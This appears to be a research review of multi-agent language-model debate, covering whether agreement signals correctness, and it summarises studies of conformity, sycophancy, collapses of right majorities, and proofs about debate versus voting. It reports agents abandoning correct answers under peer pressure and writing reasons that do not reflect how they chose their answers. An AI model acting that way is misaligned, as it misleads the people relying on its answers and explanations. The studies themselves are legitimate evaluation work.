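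Debate raised Qwen3's accuracy from 84.2% to 89.4% and DeepSeek-R1's from 78.0% to 87.5%. After debating, the models failed to agree on only 148 of 10,112 questions, or 1.5%. Their agreement was therefore nearly worthless as a signal of correctness, because by the formula c − p = (1 − a)(c − d), learning that the pair agreed can raise the probability that an answer is right by at most 1.5 percentage points.

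How soon the two models agreed was more informative, at least about the kind of question. On the easiest kind, which asks whether two things go together, the second model accepted the first one's answer 93% of the time, and final accuracy was around 95%. On the hardest kind, which asks what would have happened if something had been different, the models disagreed on about a quarter of the questions, and final accuracy was 80%, which left about 750 of the 3,792 final answers wrong. Even if all 148 unresolved debates ended in wrong answers, the models agreed on about 600 wrong answers.

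### Quick and slow agreement

Agents usually agree on easy questions at once, so the agreements that form later come disproportionately from questions that divided them. This would make late agreement less reliable even if no agent gave in to pressure.

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. Prediction markets pay out according to whether an event happened, and Kota had three models decide this for 1,189 questions, using the same retrieved documents. When all three agreed in the first, blind round, they were right about 80% of the time. On the other 187 questions, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing, whether or not the models agreed after the second round. In that study, agreement reached through discussion was no better a sign of a correct answer than continued disagreement.

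In *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026), agents debated whether documents were relevant to a search query, and they continued debating 651 cases through round five after agreeing in round one. The rate of spurious consensus was 5.0% at the start and 5.1% at the end, so quick agreement was fairly dependable and further discussion did not remove the errors. Results were worse for cases that were still ambiguous after round two, because more rounds pushed the agents toward agreeing that the document was irrelevant, often wrongly.

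However, early agreement is not always reliable. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) tested a rule that stops a debate as soon as all agents agree. Accuracy on the debates that stopped before the last round ranged from 67.9% to 94.9%, so early agreement alone did not show how likely an answer was to be correct. Of the cases in which the agents initially disagreed, 23.9% ended in agreement on a wrong answer.

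Du and colleagues' finding that slower debates gave better answers seems to conflict with Kota's result, but they can both be true because the studies made different comparisons. Du and colleagues compared prompts, some of which told agents to hold more firmly to their own solutions, while Kota compared different questions under one procedure. Agents that yield less easily may keep more right answers, and the questions that take longest under any given prompt may still be the hard ones.

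Round-by-round averages can mislead in a similar way. In a pilot with 50 GPQA Diamond questions, *When Order Matters* (2026) found that unanimity among three agents and the accuracy of their majority answer both rose until about round four, then levelled off. The discussion evidently helped, but the two curves don't show that the questions the agents agreed on were the ones they got right, because accuracy could have risen just as much on questions that stayed split.

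### Prompts that produce more agreement

If agreement tracked correctness, a change that made agents agree more often should not make their agreed answers less accurate. Shen and colleagues tested such changes by telling agents how to relate to one another, without changing the debate procedure. They varied how agents were told to respond to one another's proposals, how favorably to regard one another, and how much to trust one another's statements, each on a range from fully negative to fully positive. They tested all three on two teams, one of open-weight models and one of OpenAI models.

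The results differed by test, and the counts below compare the fully positive prompts with the fully negative ones across the six combinations of team and relation:

| Test | Questions | Consensus accuracy higher | Consensus accuracy lower |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| GPQA Diamond | all 198 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

On GPQA Diamond, friendlier attitudes and greater trust raised consensus accuracy for both teams, while instructions to follow one another's proposals lowered it. Across the two tests, friendlier prompts increased agreement in all six comparisons for the open-weight team, but in only one of six for the OpenAI team.

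Prompting models to agree more can make their agreement a weaker sign of correctness. When the open-weight team on MMLU-Pro was told to follow others' proposals, it agreed on more than twice as many of the initially disputed questions as when the prompt discouraged agreement. Consensus accuracy fell by 8.5 points, though the 95% confidence interval is wide (1.0 to 15.8 points). If the same questions were initially disputed under both prompts, which is only roughly true, the additional agreements were correct about 52% of the time. That is far better than guessing among ten options, but clearly worse than the 67% for agreements reached when the prompt discouraged them.

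A correct two-to-one majority turned into a wrong consensus 1.9% of the time under the compliant prompt and 2.8% under the contrary one, a difference within the margin of error. The additional wrong agreements under the compliant prompt must therefore have come mostly from questions where the majority was already wrong or all three agents began with different answers. Batra and colleagues likewise found that consensus usually followed the initial majority, even when it was wrong, and that unanimous errors rose as a result.

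Agents also often agree without such prompts. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) replayed discussions by 100 human groups of the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each model agent started from one participant's answer from before the discussion. In the comparison covering the most groups, the model groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups, and their consensus did not track collective accuracy. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, finished three rounds of debate with 90.1% consensus and 60.7% accuracy.

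### Where agreement still separates right from wrong

Agreement after debate is still somewhat informative when questions vary widely in difficulty. In Wu and colleagues' logic puzzles, agents agreed less and were less accurate on larger puzzles, whichever models took part. A group that fails to agree has therefore probably met one of the harder puzzles. Agreement can help sort questions by difficulty, but it is less useful for choosing between two answers to the same hard question.

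The form of the answer may matter too. Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, had GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro debate questions from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. After each round, a judge model scored from 0 to 1 how closely the three positions agreed. The average scores were as follows:

| Test | Debates ending in a right answer | Debates ending in a wrong answer |
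|---|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| MMLU | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Strong agreement was a sign of a right answer on GSM8K but not on MMLU, where the agents agreed just as closely when they were wrong. One likely reason is that, as with blind answers, agents give the same wrong number less often than they pick the same wrong multiple-choice option.

Morandi used the scores to decide when a debate could stop. On GSM8K, 98% of debates stopped after one round. Accuracy was 97.0%, compared with 99.0% when every debate ran for five rounds, a difference within the margin of error. On MMLU, 99.5% of debates ran to the eight-round limit because the scores rarely justified stopping earlier.

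However, the contrast between the two tests is based on very few errors. Morandi estimated each pair of averages from 40 questions. At the accuracy these models reached in the main test, they would get two or three of 40 questions wrong on MMLU and probably no more than one on GSM8K.

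## Why do debating models come to agree?

An agent may change its answer during a debate because it reconsidered, as it might have done alone, because it followed the other agents' answers, or because their arguments persuaded it. Researchers separate these causes by varying what the agents see. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* did this with control conditions, in which a second look alone produced most of the rise in unanimity.

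### Separating second thoughts from peer influence

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions blind. They then took 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed and had each agent answer again under three conditions, starting from the same blind answer each time:

- Self-reflection: the agent reconsiders without seeing anything from the others.
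- Stance only: the agent sees the other four agents' answers.
- Full reasoning: the agent sees their answers and their reasoning.

Five agents each answered 1,040 questions, for a total of 5,200 answers. The agents changed 37.0% of their answers under self-reflection, with no peer present, 46.9% when they saw their peers' answers, and 50.6% when they also saw their peers' reasoning.

Because every agent went through all three conditions, Hao and colleagues could also sort the pairs by the least information that produced a change:

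| What the agent did | Pairs | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Changed its answer with no peers | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Stable alone, but adopted a peer's answer when shown answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Adopted a peer's answer only when shown reasoning | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Of the remaining pairs, 1,687 never changed and 143 fit none of these patterns. The second row, which the researchers call strict conformity, covers 29.3% of the 3,277 pairs that were stable under self-reflection. Self-reflection corrected far more answers than it made wrong, and conformity corrected slightly more. In the third row, reasoning made slightly more answers wrong than it corrected, though the difference could be due to chance. That row is also a hard test of argument, because it excludes every agent that had already changed its answer after seeing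 the others' answers without their reasoning.

The 37% figure depends heavily on the model and the prompt. Qwen3-Plus changed 74% of its answers under self-reflection, but only 48% when it saw its peers' answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed only 12% under self-reflection. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. A single self-reflection run cannot show that an agent's answer is stable, so more of the apparent conformity may come from agents changing their minds without peer influence.

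In a separate experiment, Hao and colleagues gave agents a correct starting answer and showed them one peer with a wrong one. They chose 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, so the differences between presentations matter more than the overall rates:

| How the peer presented the wrong answer | GPT-4o adopted it | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
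| With generic text that solves nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| With a plausible wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

All three models changed their answers more often in response to an argument about the question than to empty text, so the content of an argument does seem to matter. But because these arguments were wrong, an agent persuaded by an argument has not necessarily moved toward the right answer.

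### Conformity and sycophancy

Researchers often describe these changes in social terms. *Conformity* means changing an answer to match the group's. *Sycophancy* means being too agreeable at the expense of accuracy, and researchers first studied it in models that give in to their users. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) extended the term to agents that put harmony with one another ahead of their task.

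Yao and colleagues wrote prompts for eight levels of agreeableness, from a "troublemaker" that readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that avoids conflict. Groups of only peacemakers did worst, and groups that mixed the two did best. In debates without these prompts, when two agents disagreed and one was right, they failed to end up both right in 55–63% of cases on MMLU-Pro and 80–86% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Agreeable agents can damage a debate, but these failure rates don't show that agreeableness was the cause. They include debates in which the agents never agreed, and an agent may also give up a right answer because a wrong argument looks sound.

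Much of what looks like conformity occurs without another agent. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) asked six open-weight models multiple-choice questions, then asked again with six added lines such as "The answer is B", where B was the wrong option most plausible to that model.

| What the model saw before answering again | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---:|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
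| Six lines with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same answer from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Attributing the wrong answer to ordinary speakers made it slightly less influential, and only attributing it to an expert panel made it much more influential. Six lines giving the right answer corrected 63.1% of wrong answers. The same lines also turned 25.7% of right answers wrong, so some of the effect of repetition is probably disruption. The models were also small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and had to answer without writing any reasoning. Still, group debate puts other agents' answers into each agent's prompt, so agents can adopt an answer just because it appears there several times.

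### Before the agent writes its reasons

Batra and colleagues tested whether the written reasoning in a transcript shows why an agent changed its mind. They ran debates between three copies of a small open-weight model on 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral values and safety. In a matched control, which they call reflection, the agents reconsidered for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's responses.

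They took the replies in which an agent had changed its answer, removed the reasoning it had written, and forced it to answer at once. The table gives the share of cases in which this early answer matched the one the agent had gone on to give:

| Model | After reading peers | In reflection |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

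In about half to two-thirds of the answer changes made in debate, the new answer was already set before the agent wrote any reasoning. An agent's explanation of why it switched is therefore poor evidence of how it reached the new answer. The gap between the columns is partly to be expected, though, because in a debate the new answer is usually in the prompt, while an agent working alone has to find it.

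An agent that decides early may still have considered its peers' arguments, because it had already read them. To see which part of a peer's message mattered, Batra and colleagues measured how far each part shifted the model's probabilities from the agent's old answer toward the peer's. For Qwen, the peer's bare answer multiplied the odds of the peer's answer over the old one by about 1.8. The peer's reasoning without the final answer line multiplied them by about 3.7.

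This seems to conflict with *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, in which peers' verdicts alone produced nearly as much agreement as verdicts with reasons. However, the judges in that study saw only short extracts of one another's reasoning. Full reasoning usually reveals its conclusion even without the last line, so the 3.7 may include some of the effect of seeing the answer.

The peer's description also affected whether models gave its answer. The researchers introduced the peer as a tenured professor or a member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. Changing a poor record to a strong one multiplied the odds that the model gave the peer's answer by about 1.8 for Qwen, 2.4 for Llama and 6.7 for Gemma. Changing the member of the public to a professor multiplied those odds by about 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2 respectively. A professor with a poor record was less persuasive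 than a peer with no description. Giving more weight to reliability than to rank is sensible, but the record was only a claim in the prompt, and a false claim would presumably have worked as well.

The models also favored their own earlier responses. When Batra and colleagues relabelled a peer's response as the agent's own, without changing its wording, the odds that the agent would give that response's answer rose two- to fourfold. This preference works against conformity and may help explain why some agents keep their answers when others disagree.

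### Saying "I agree" without changing an answer

Agents can also express agreement without changing their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three recent models debate 50 survey questions on political and social issues, none of which had a correct answer. With each reply, a model rated its agreement with the message it was answering and separately gave its current answer to the survey question. Qian told the models to be friendly, neutral or hostile, and varied this instruction from turn to turn.

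The agreement in these transcripts mostly reflects the tone the models were told to take. Across groups, models strongly agreed with 71–96% of messages under friendly instructions and 10–19% under hostile ones. Yet in the two-model debates, they changed their answers in only 4–5% of turns. Over whole debates, they kept their first answer in 92–97% of cases.

Agreeing with another model's message is also different from sharing its answer to the question. In one debate, GPT-5.6 Terra and Inkling both rejected the claim that university matters more for boys than for girls. Terra marked its reply "strongly agree" while challenging two of Inkling's reasons. The models already gave the same answer, so neither had to change it.

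An explicit concession to an objection seems to be a better sign that a model has changed its position than general agreement. When a model strongly agreed with a peer's criticism, it changed its answer every time in groups of GPT-5.6 models and 55% of the time in groups of models from different developers, though each figure is based on 20 or fewer turns.

Qian also secretly told some models to oppose the message they were answering. The models that received these replies strongly agreed with only 6.3% of them, compared with 50.0% in the ordinary debates, but changed their answers about as often (7.7% of the time, compared with 6.4%).

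This tendency to keep the same answer seems to conflict with the near-total convergence that Batra and colleagues found after twelve rounds of debate, but they measured convergence in groups that started out split, while many of Qian's debaters may have agreed from the start. Opinion questions also contain no mistake for a debater to find. The studies may also differ in how likely their models were to keep an answer once they had stated it. The probability that Qwen3.8-27B gave to its chosen option rose from 46% to 93% when the prompt included its own earlier answer.

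Hiding the earlier answer can have the opposite effect. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, had models complete factual statements, such as one about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. Three scripted peers then gave the same wrong answer, for example Rome. Qwen3.5-4B adopted the peers' answer 8% of the time when its own earlier answer was visible and 89% of the time when it was hidden. The other three models adopted the peers' answer 25%, 39% and 90% of the time when their own earlier answers were visible.

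Ni and Zou then searched the models' internal activity for the unstated step in the reasoning, here Spain. In three of the four models, agents that had switched to the peers' answer still carried clear traces of the original country or city. When the earlier answer was hidden, this was true in all four. An agent can therefore repeat the majority's answer while its internal activity still contains the fact that contradicts it. This doesn't show that the agent privately disagrees, because a model can work out Spain from the question alone, and the same agents also carried traces of the step that led to the wrong answer.

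### When deferring makes sense

Wu and colleagues found that agents in a correct majority stayed right more than 97% of the time on logic puzzles. Agents in a wrong majority ended up right only 3.6% of the time for the weakest model and 34.4% for the strongest. The researchers attribute these low figures to majority pressure, but they also reflect the agents' own difficulty with the puzzles, since each agent in a wrong majority had chosen the wrong answer itself. Agents rarely left a wrong majority, but of all the changes they made, this one was the most strongly linked to a correct final solution.

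Following a majority is often the best thing an agent can do. Suppose three agents answer a true-or-false question, each with an independent 70% chance of being right, and one finds that the other two disagree with it. There are two possibilities:

- It is right and both others are wrong: 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.063.
- It is wrong and both others are right: 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.147.

The other two are therefore right with probability 0.147 / 0.210, or 70%. Switching to their answer raises the agent's chance of being right from 30% to 70%. If the other two always make the same mistakes, their two answers are no more evidence than one, and the agent is as likely to be right as they are.

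The agent's decision to switch is sensible, but it makes the group look more reliable to a reader than it is. All three agents now agree, but their answer is still only 70% likely to be right. Three agents that had agreed independently would be right 93% of the time.

Models respond strongly to how many peers share an answer. In Hao and colleagues' main experiment, agents with a stable, correct answer abandoned it for a peer's wrong one about 6% of the time when three of the four peers agreed with them. When none did, they abandoned it 68% of the time after seeing only the peers' answers and 96% of the time after also seeing their reasoning.

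The researchers also tested the helpful side of this on 250 questions that an agent had answered wrongly and would not correct alone. They varied how many of its four peers gave the right answer:

| Peers with the right answer | Agents right after seeing peers' answers |
|---:|---:|
| 0 of 4 | 5.6% |
| 1 of 4 | 14.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 61.2% |
| 3 of 4 | 89.2% |

Every agent began with a wrong answer, so these figures could only improve and don't measure the overall benefit of debate. They show that a correct majority can lead most agents to the right answer when they cannot reach it alone. But in the ordinary debates, only 11% of the agents with a stable wrong answer faced a correct majority, and 49% had no peer with the right answer.

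An agent also has more reason to defer when it is unsure. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked seven models the same questions 50 to 100 times to see how much their answers varied, then had a user suggest a new, wrong option. Across four sets of questions, the models switched on average 10–29% of the time when their answers had never varied and 30–40% when they had. Uncertainty explains part of the switching, but models also gave up answers they had chosen every time. The suggestions in this study came from users rather than peers, but *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports a similar pattern in groups, where twelve models tended to conform most on the hardest tasks.

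Discouraging conformity in general may do little good. When Hao and colleagues used prompts to encourage independent thinking in the agents most likely to switch answers, both harmful and helpful switches became less common, and accuracy did not detectably change.

### How many independent opinions remain

These causes combine to make debating models tend to be right or wrong together. Batra and colleagues found that unanimous wrong answers were more common after three rounds of debate than after reflection, by 3.1 percentage points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama. When a two-to-one split became unanimous, the models settled on the original majority's answer in 73–83% of cases.

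To measure the lost independence, they used the same effective number of independent votes that Kohli calculated for judges that never spoke to one another. For three agents, the formula becomes

3 / (1 + 2ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the agents' being right.

Suppose three agents answer 100 true-or-false questions, once after thinking alone and once after a debate:

| | All three right | Two right | One right | None right |
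|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| After thinking alone | 35 | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| After debate | 58 | 2 | 2 | 38 |

The average agent and the majority are each right 60% of the time in both rows. After thinking alone, the three agents split two to one on 50 of the 100 questions. In each split, two of the three pairs contain one right and one wrong agent, so a pair differs on 50 × 2/3, or about 33, questions. Independent agents with the same accuracy would differ on 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%, of the questions. The correlation between agents is therefore 1 − 33.3/48 = 0.31, which gives 3 / 1.61, or about 1.9, effective voters. After the debate, a pair differs on fewer than 3 questions, so the correlation rises to 0.94 and the number of effective voters falls to about 1.04.

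Unanimous answers are also correct less often after the debate (60%, 58 of 96) than after the agents think alone (70%, 35 of 50).

The measured values are close to those in this example. On questions that initially split the group, Batra and colleagues found 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters after twelve rounds of debate and 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reflection. Each group had three copies of one model with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters, so larger or mixed groups may stay more independent.

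The effective number measures how much the agents' errors overlap, but it doesn't determine how accurate their majority is. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) shows mathematically that if agents sometimes all copy one answer and otherwise vote independently, adding agents can still make the majority more accurate when they vote independently, even though the effective number has a ceiling.

A low number of effective voters also doesn't prove that discussion made the models less independent. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models made trading calls on the same shares without any debate, and the three amounted to only 1.03 effective voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected from independent voters of the same accuracy. The difference between debate and reflection in the same models is therefore stronger evidence that debate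 reduces independence.

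## Does debate move a group toward the right answer?

Two published proofs give opposite answers. One shows that when similar agents exchange answers, each agent's chance of being right stays the same on average. The other concludes that debate beats a vote on the answers agents give before seeing each other's. The proofs differ mainly on whether right answers persuade other agents more than wrong ones do, which depends on the models and the questions. In experiments, debate often corrects more wrong majorities than it overturns right ones, especially when the first vote was poor. But agents that revise their answers alone often do about as well.

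### Why exchanging answers can leave accuracy unchanged

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) represents an agent's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The agent gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. In each round of debate, the agent reads every agent's last answer, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight for each agent that gave it.

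Suppose five identical agents each put a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each is right with probability 60%. If four of them give the right answer, every agent adds 4 to the right answer's weight and 1 to the wrong one's. The weights become 7 and 3, and belief in the right answer rises to 70%. If only two give the right answer, the weights become 5 and 5, and belief falls to 50%. On average three of the five are right, which gives weights of 6 and 4, so the average belief stays at 60%.

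The same holds for any numbers. Let S be an agent's total weight, p the share of it on the right answer, and n the number of answers the agent reads. If each of those answers is right with probability p, the agent can expect np right ones, so its expected new belief is

(pS + np) / (S + n) = p

A *martingale* is a process whose expected next value always equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. A particular debate may move the agents far toward the truth or away from it, but on average it moves them in neither direction.

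The result requires each agent's belief to match the average belief of the agents it reads. Copies of one model that all read one another meet this condition. It can fail when each agent reads only some of the others, as when four agents are arranged in a ring and read only their neighbors. If the agents differ, the group's combined belief is still a martingale as long as they all read one another and have the same total weight, which makes their beliefs equally hard to change.

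Debate can still make a majority vote less accurate even when the average agent gets no worse. If three agents are each right with probability 0.6, and all adopt the blind answer of one of them, chosen at random, their unanimous answer is right with probability 0.6. A majority vote on their independent blind answers would have been right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. Choi and colleagues' agents copy only partially, so their vote loses less accuracy. With three agents and starting weights of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, one round of debate lowers the vote's accuracy from 0.648 to 0.642.

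The model leaves out the arguments, so every answer adds the same weight whether or not the reasoning behind it is sound. The proof therefore describes agents that cannot tell good arguments from bad ones, and only experiments can show whether real language models are like that.

### Voting compared with debate

Choi and colleagues compared the two methods on seven tests, with five copies of a small model in each group. These are the average scores:

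| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote on five blind answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Qwen's two-round deficit comes entirely from a test of short arithmetic expressions, on which voting scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six tests, voting averaged 73.2% and two rounds of debate 73.4%. Llama's groups scored 2.5 points higher with voting than with debate even when the arithmetic test was excluded.

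To test the martingale, the researchers ran the next round of a debate five times from the same starting point, using formal logic questions. The agents' average accuracy moved by no more than 2.3 points, as the theory predicts. Small changes can add up, though, and over five rounds of ordinary debate on the same subject, the average Qwen agent's accuracy fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. The published round-by-round averages also seem to start after the first exchange. On arithmetic, the first average is 54.0%, while a single Qwen agent scored 81.4%, so the nearly flat curve may leave out the largest change.

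These results contradict Du and colleagues' 2023 finding that debate beats voting, and the difference may be partly due to how software extracted the answers. On the GSM8K word problems, Choi and colleagues got 75.3% for debate and 67.0% for voting with the 2023 study's extraction method. When they told agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting scored 94.0%.

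### A proof that debate beats voting

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, do give arguments a role. They suppose that each response expresses an underlying interpretation of the question, which they call a concept, and that one concept is the true one. Each agent uses the question and everyone's responses to update its belief about which concept is true, following Bayes' rule. Their proof assumes that:

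- agents are more likely to answer correctly under the true concept than under any other;
- to every agent, the question itself fits the true concept better than any other;
- no agent rules out any concept completely;
- once the concept is fixed, the agents' responses are independent;
- at least one blind response fits the true concept better than any other.

Hu and colleagues call the last of these an initial seed of correct reasoning. They conclude that accuracy rises in every round and that the final vote is more accurate than the first.

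The second and last assumptions build in a pull toward the truth that the weights model lacks. Even so, one good response may not be enough to move the group toward the right answer. Suppose that response is three times as likely under the true concept as under a rival, while two other responses are each twice as likely under the rival. Together they multiply the odds of the true concept against the rival by 3 × ½ × ½ = ¾, so belief shifts toward the rival. The proof shows that a group with a good response does better than a group without one, but not that the group improves on its own previous round.

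The comparison with voting has a more serious gap. The proof treats the first vote as no more accurate than the average agent, apart from a discrepancy that is supposed to become negligible in large groups. But if the agents are independent and each is right 60% of the time, the discrepancy grows with the size of the group, and a vote among 101 of them is right about 98% of the time. Debate could therefore make the average agent more accurate in every round and still do worse than that vote.

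The experimental results were also mixed. Hu and colleagues ran groups of seven agents on 22 combinations of model and test. Debate scored higher than voting in 15, lower in six and the same in one, and most of the differences were within the margin of error. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest model, gained 0.8 to 4.1 points on all six of its tests. Llama-3.1-8B lost 7.8 points on a test of judging whether statements about sport are plausible.

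Their rule for ending a debate shows that a group can settle on a wrong answer. After each round, they count how many of the seven agents answered each question correctly and fit a curve (a mixture of two beta-binomial distributions) to the counts for the whole test. They stop the debate when the curve has barely changed for two rounds in a row. This happened after two to eight rounds, and accuracy was within about one point of the ten-round result. On JudgeBench, a test of choosing the better of two responses, the curve had nearly settled by the second round because the agents in most groups were either all right or all wrong. The rule also needs an answer key, so it can help choose the length of a debate but cannot be used to check whether a new answer is correct.

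### When a shared mistake grows stronger

Hu and colleagues took the idea of concepts from earlier work, including *Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024), which used it to explain how debate can fail. Estornell and Liu proved that as a group of identical agents grows, the chance that another round changes the group's most likely concept approaches zero. They also proved that if enough responses share a concept, those responses outweigh both the other responses and the question.

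Their third result is that a group's expected accuracy at the end of a debate falls as more of its agents share a misconception. They define a model as having a misconception if it finds a false concept a better fit than the true one for more than half of the questions that the true concept generates. Hu and colleagues assume instead that every agent finds the true concept the better fit, so their proof doesn't apply where agents share a misconception. Different models often choose the same wrong answer, which suggests that such cases are common.

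Estornell and Liu proposed passing only the most dissimilar responses to the next round, so that repeated ones carry less weight. When Hu and colleagues tried a version of this, it didn't consistently improve accuracy.

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* that the two proofs are compatible. They say debate is neutral when agents are alike and influence one another equally, and corrective when at least one has a strong, correct response. But in the weights model, a group's expected belief doesn't change even when one agent has the right answer, because that answer counts no more than any other. Debate moves a group toward the right answer only if right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones, or if the agents that hold them are harder to persuade.

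In the weights model, an agent with a larger total weight is harder to move, and this can affect whether debate helps the group. Suppose one agent believes the right answer with probability 90% and has a total weight of 20, while another believes it with probability 30% and has a total weight of 2. After they read each other's answers once, their expected beliefs are 87% and 45%, so the average rises from 60% to 66%. If the weights are swapped, so that the mistaken agent is harder to move, the average falls to 54%.

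### Counting corrections and collapses

Overall accuracy can hide how much a debate changed. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, therefore recorded whether the majority was right before and after each debate. In one of their runs, three copies of GLM-4.6 debated 200 MMLU-Pro questions for three rounds:

| | Final majority right | Final majority wrong | Total |
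|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Initial majority right | 146 | 6 (collapses) | 152 |
| Initial majority wrong | 5 (corrections) | 43 | 48 |
| Total | 151 | 49 | 200 |

Accuracy went from 76.0% to 75.5%, a change of one question, although the debate had changed whether the majority was right on eleven.

If q is the share of majorities that are right at the start, c the share of those that collapse, and k the share of wrong majorities that debate corrects, accuracy changes by

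(1 − q)k − qc

GLM-4.6 corrected 10.4% of its wrong majorities and lost 3.9% of its right ones. It still did slightly worse overall after debate, because it started with about three times as many right majorities as wrong ones. At the same rates, a group that started with half its majorities right would have gained about 3 percentage points. The more accurate a group is at the start, the higher its correction rate must be relative to its loss rate for debate to help.

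In their main experiment, Li and colleagues counted 253 collapses in 6,925 MMLU-Pro debates between copies of the same model. Three small open-weight models, Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, accounted for 248 of them. About 59% of the collapses began in the first round. How often a model changed its answers was a poor guide to its risk of collapse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at almost the same rate, but Sonnet lost 2.2% of its correct majorities and Llama lost 8.5%.

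One way to prevent collapses is to keep the blind vote in every debate and ignore what follows. Li and colleagues calculated that in the 6,525 debates between open-weight models, this would have prevented 251 collapses but lost 804 corrections, lowering accuracy by 8.5 points. It would be worthwhile only for someone who considers a collapse at least 3.2 times as bad as a missed correction.

Debate clearly improved on the blind vote in these groups, and by more than the neutral model can easily explain. The groups also had plenty of room to improve, since Qwen3-4B's initial majority was right on only 45% of questions and Llama's on 51%. On GPQA, debate produced 47 corrections and 10 collapses for DeepSeek V4 Flash, compared with 21 and 20 for Mistral Small 4.

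Freezing only the risky debates is difficult because the same signs precede good and bad changes. In a smaller set of runs, disagreement among the blind answers predicted collapse well, but early disagreement also preceded corrections. A rule that Li and colleagues tuned on some models and tested on others never froze a debate. They tested a simpler rule on a separate set of 1,255 debates, keeping the blind vote whenever the majority changed in the first round. This rule prevented 74 collapses but also prevented 56 corrections, and its whole benefit came from four groups of runs in which collapses were unusually common.

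### How much of the gain comes from breaking ties

When three agents give three different answers, there is no majority. In the main experiment, Li and colleagues broke such ties by choosing the alphabetically first option, so some of the 804 corrections started from an arbitrary choice and not from a shared mistake. A follow-up with models trained to reason at length counted ties as undecided. The share of the improvement that came from ties can be worked out from its published totals:

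| Model and test | Collapses | Corrections | Net gain from ties | Change in right answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort, 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions | 43 | 78 | +46 | +81 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort, 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions | 33 | 49 | +32 | +48 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 1,324 hard mathematics problems | 72 | 22 | +91 | +41 |

The fourth column gives the number of ties that became right majorities minus the number of right majorities that became ties. In all three runs, ties account for more than half of the improvement. In the last run, debate spoiled 50 more majorities than it corrected, but the final vote was still more accurate because so many groups had started without a majority. Asking a few more copies to answer without seeing the others' answers would also settle many ties, with less computation than three rounds of debate.

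In the two gpt-oss-20b runs, debate also added less when each agent reasoned for longer beforehand. Medium reasoning effort raised the accuracy of the blind vote from 69.2% to 74.6% and reduced debate's gain from 4.1 to 2.4 percentage points.

### Debate compared with revising alone

*The Cost of Consensus* compared debate with having each agent reconsider its answer alone, using groups of ten copies of a small model. Agents read the other nine agents' reasoning in one condition, reasoning about unrelated problems in another, and only their own previous answer in a third. Each group's final answer was the most common one after three rounds. The tests were GSM-Hard, which puts large, unusual numbers into school-level word problems, and a selection of difficult subjects from MMLU.

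| Test and model | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Revising alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
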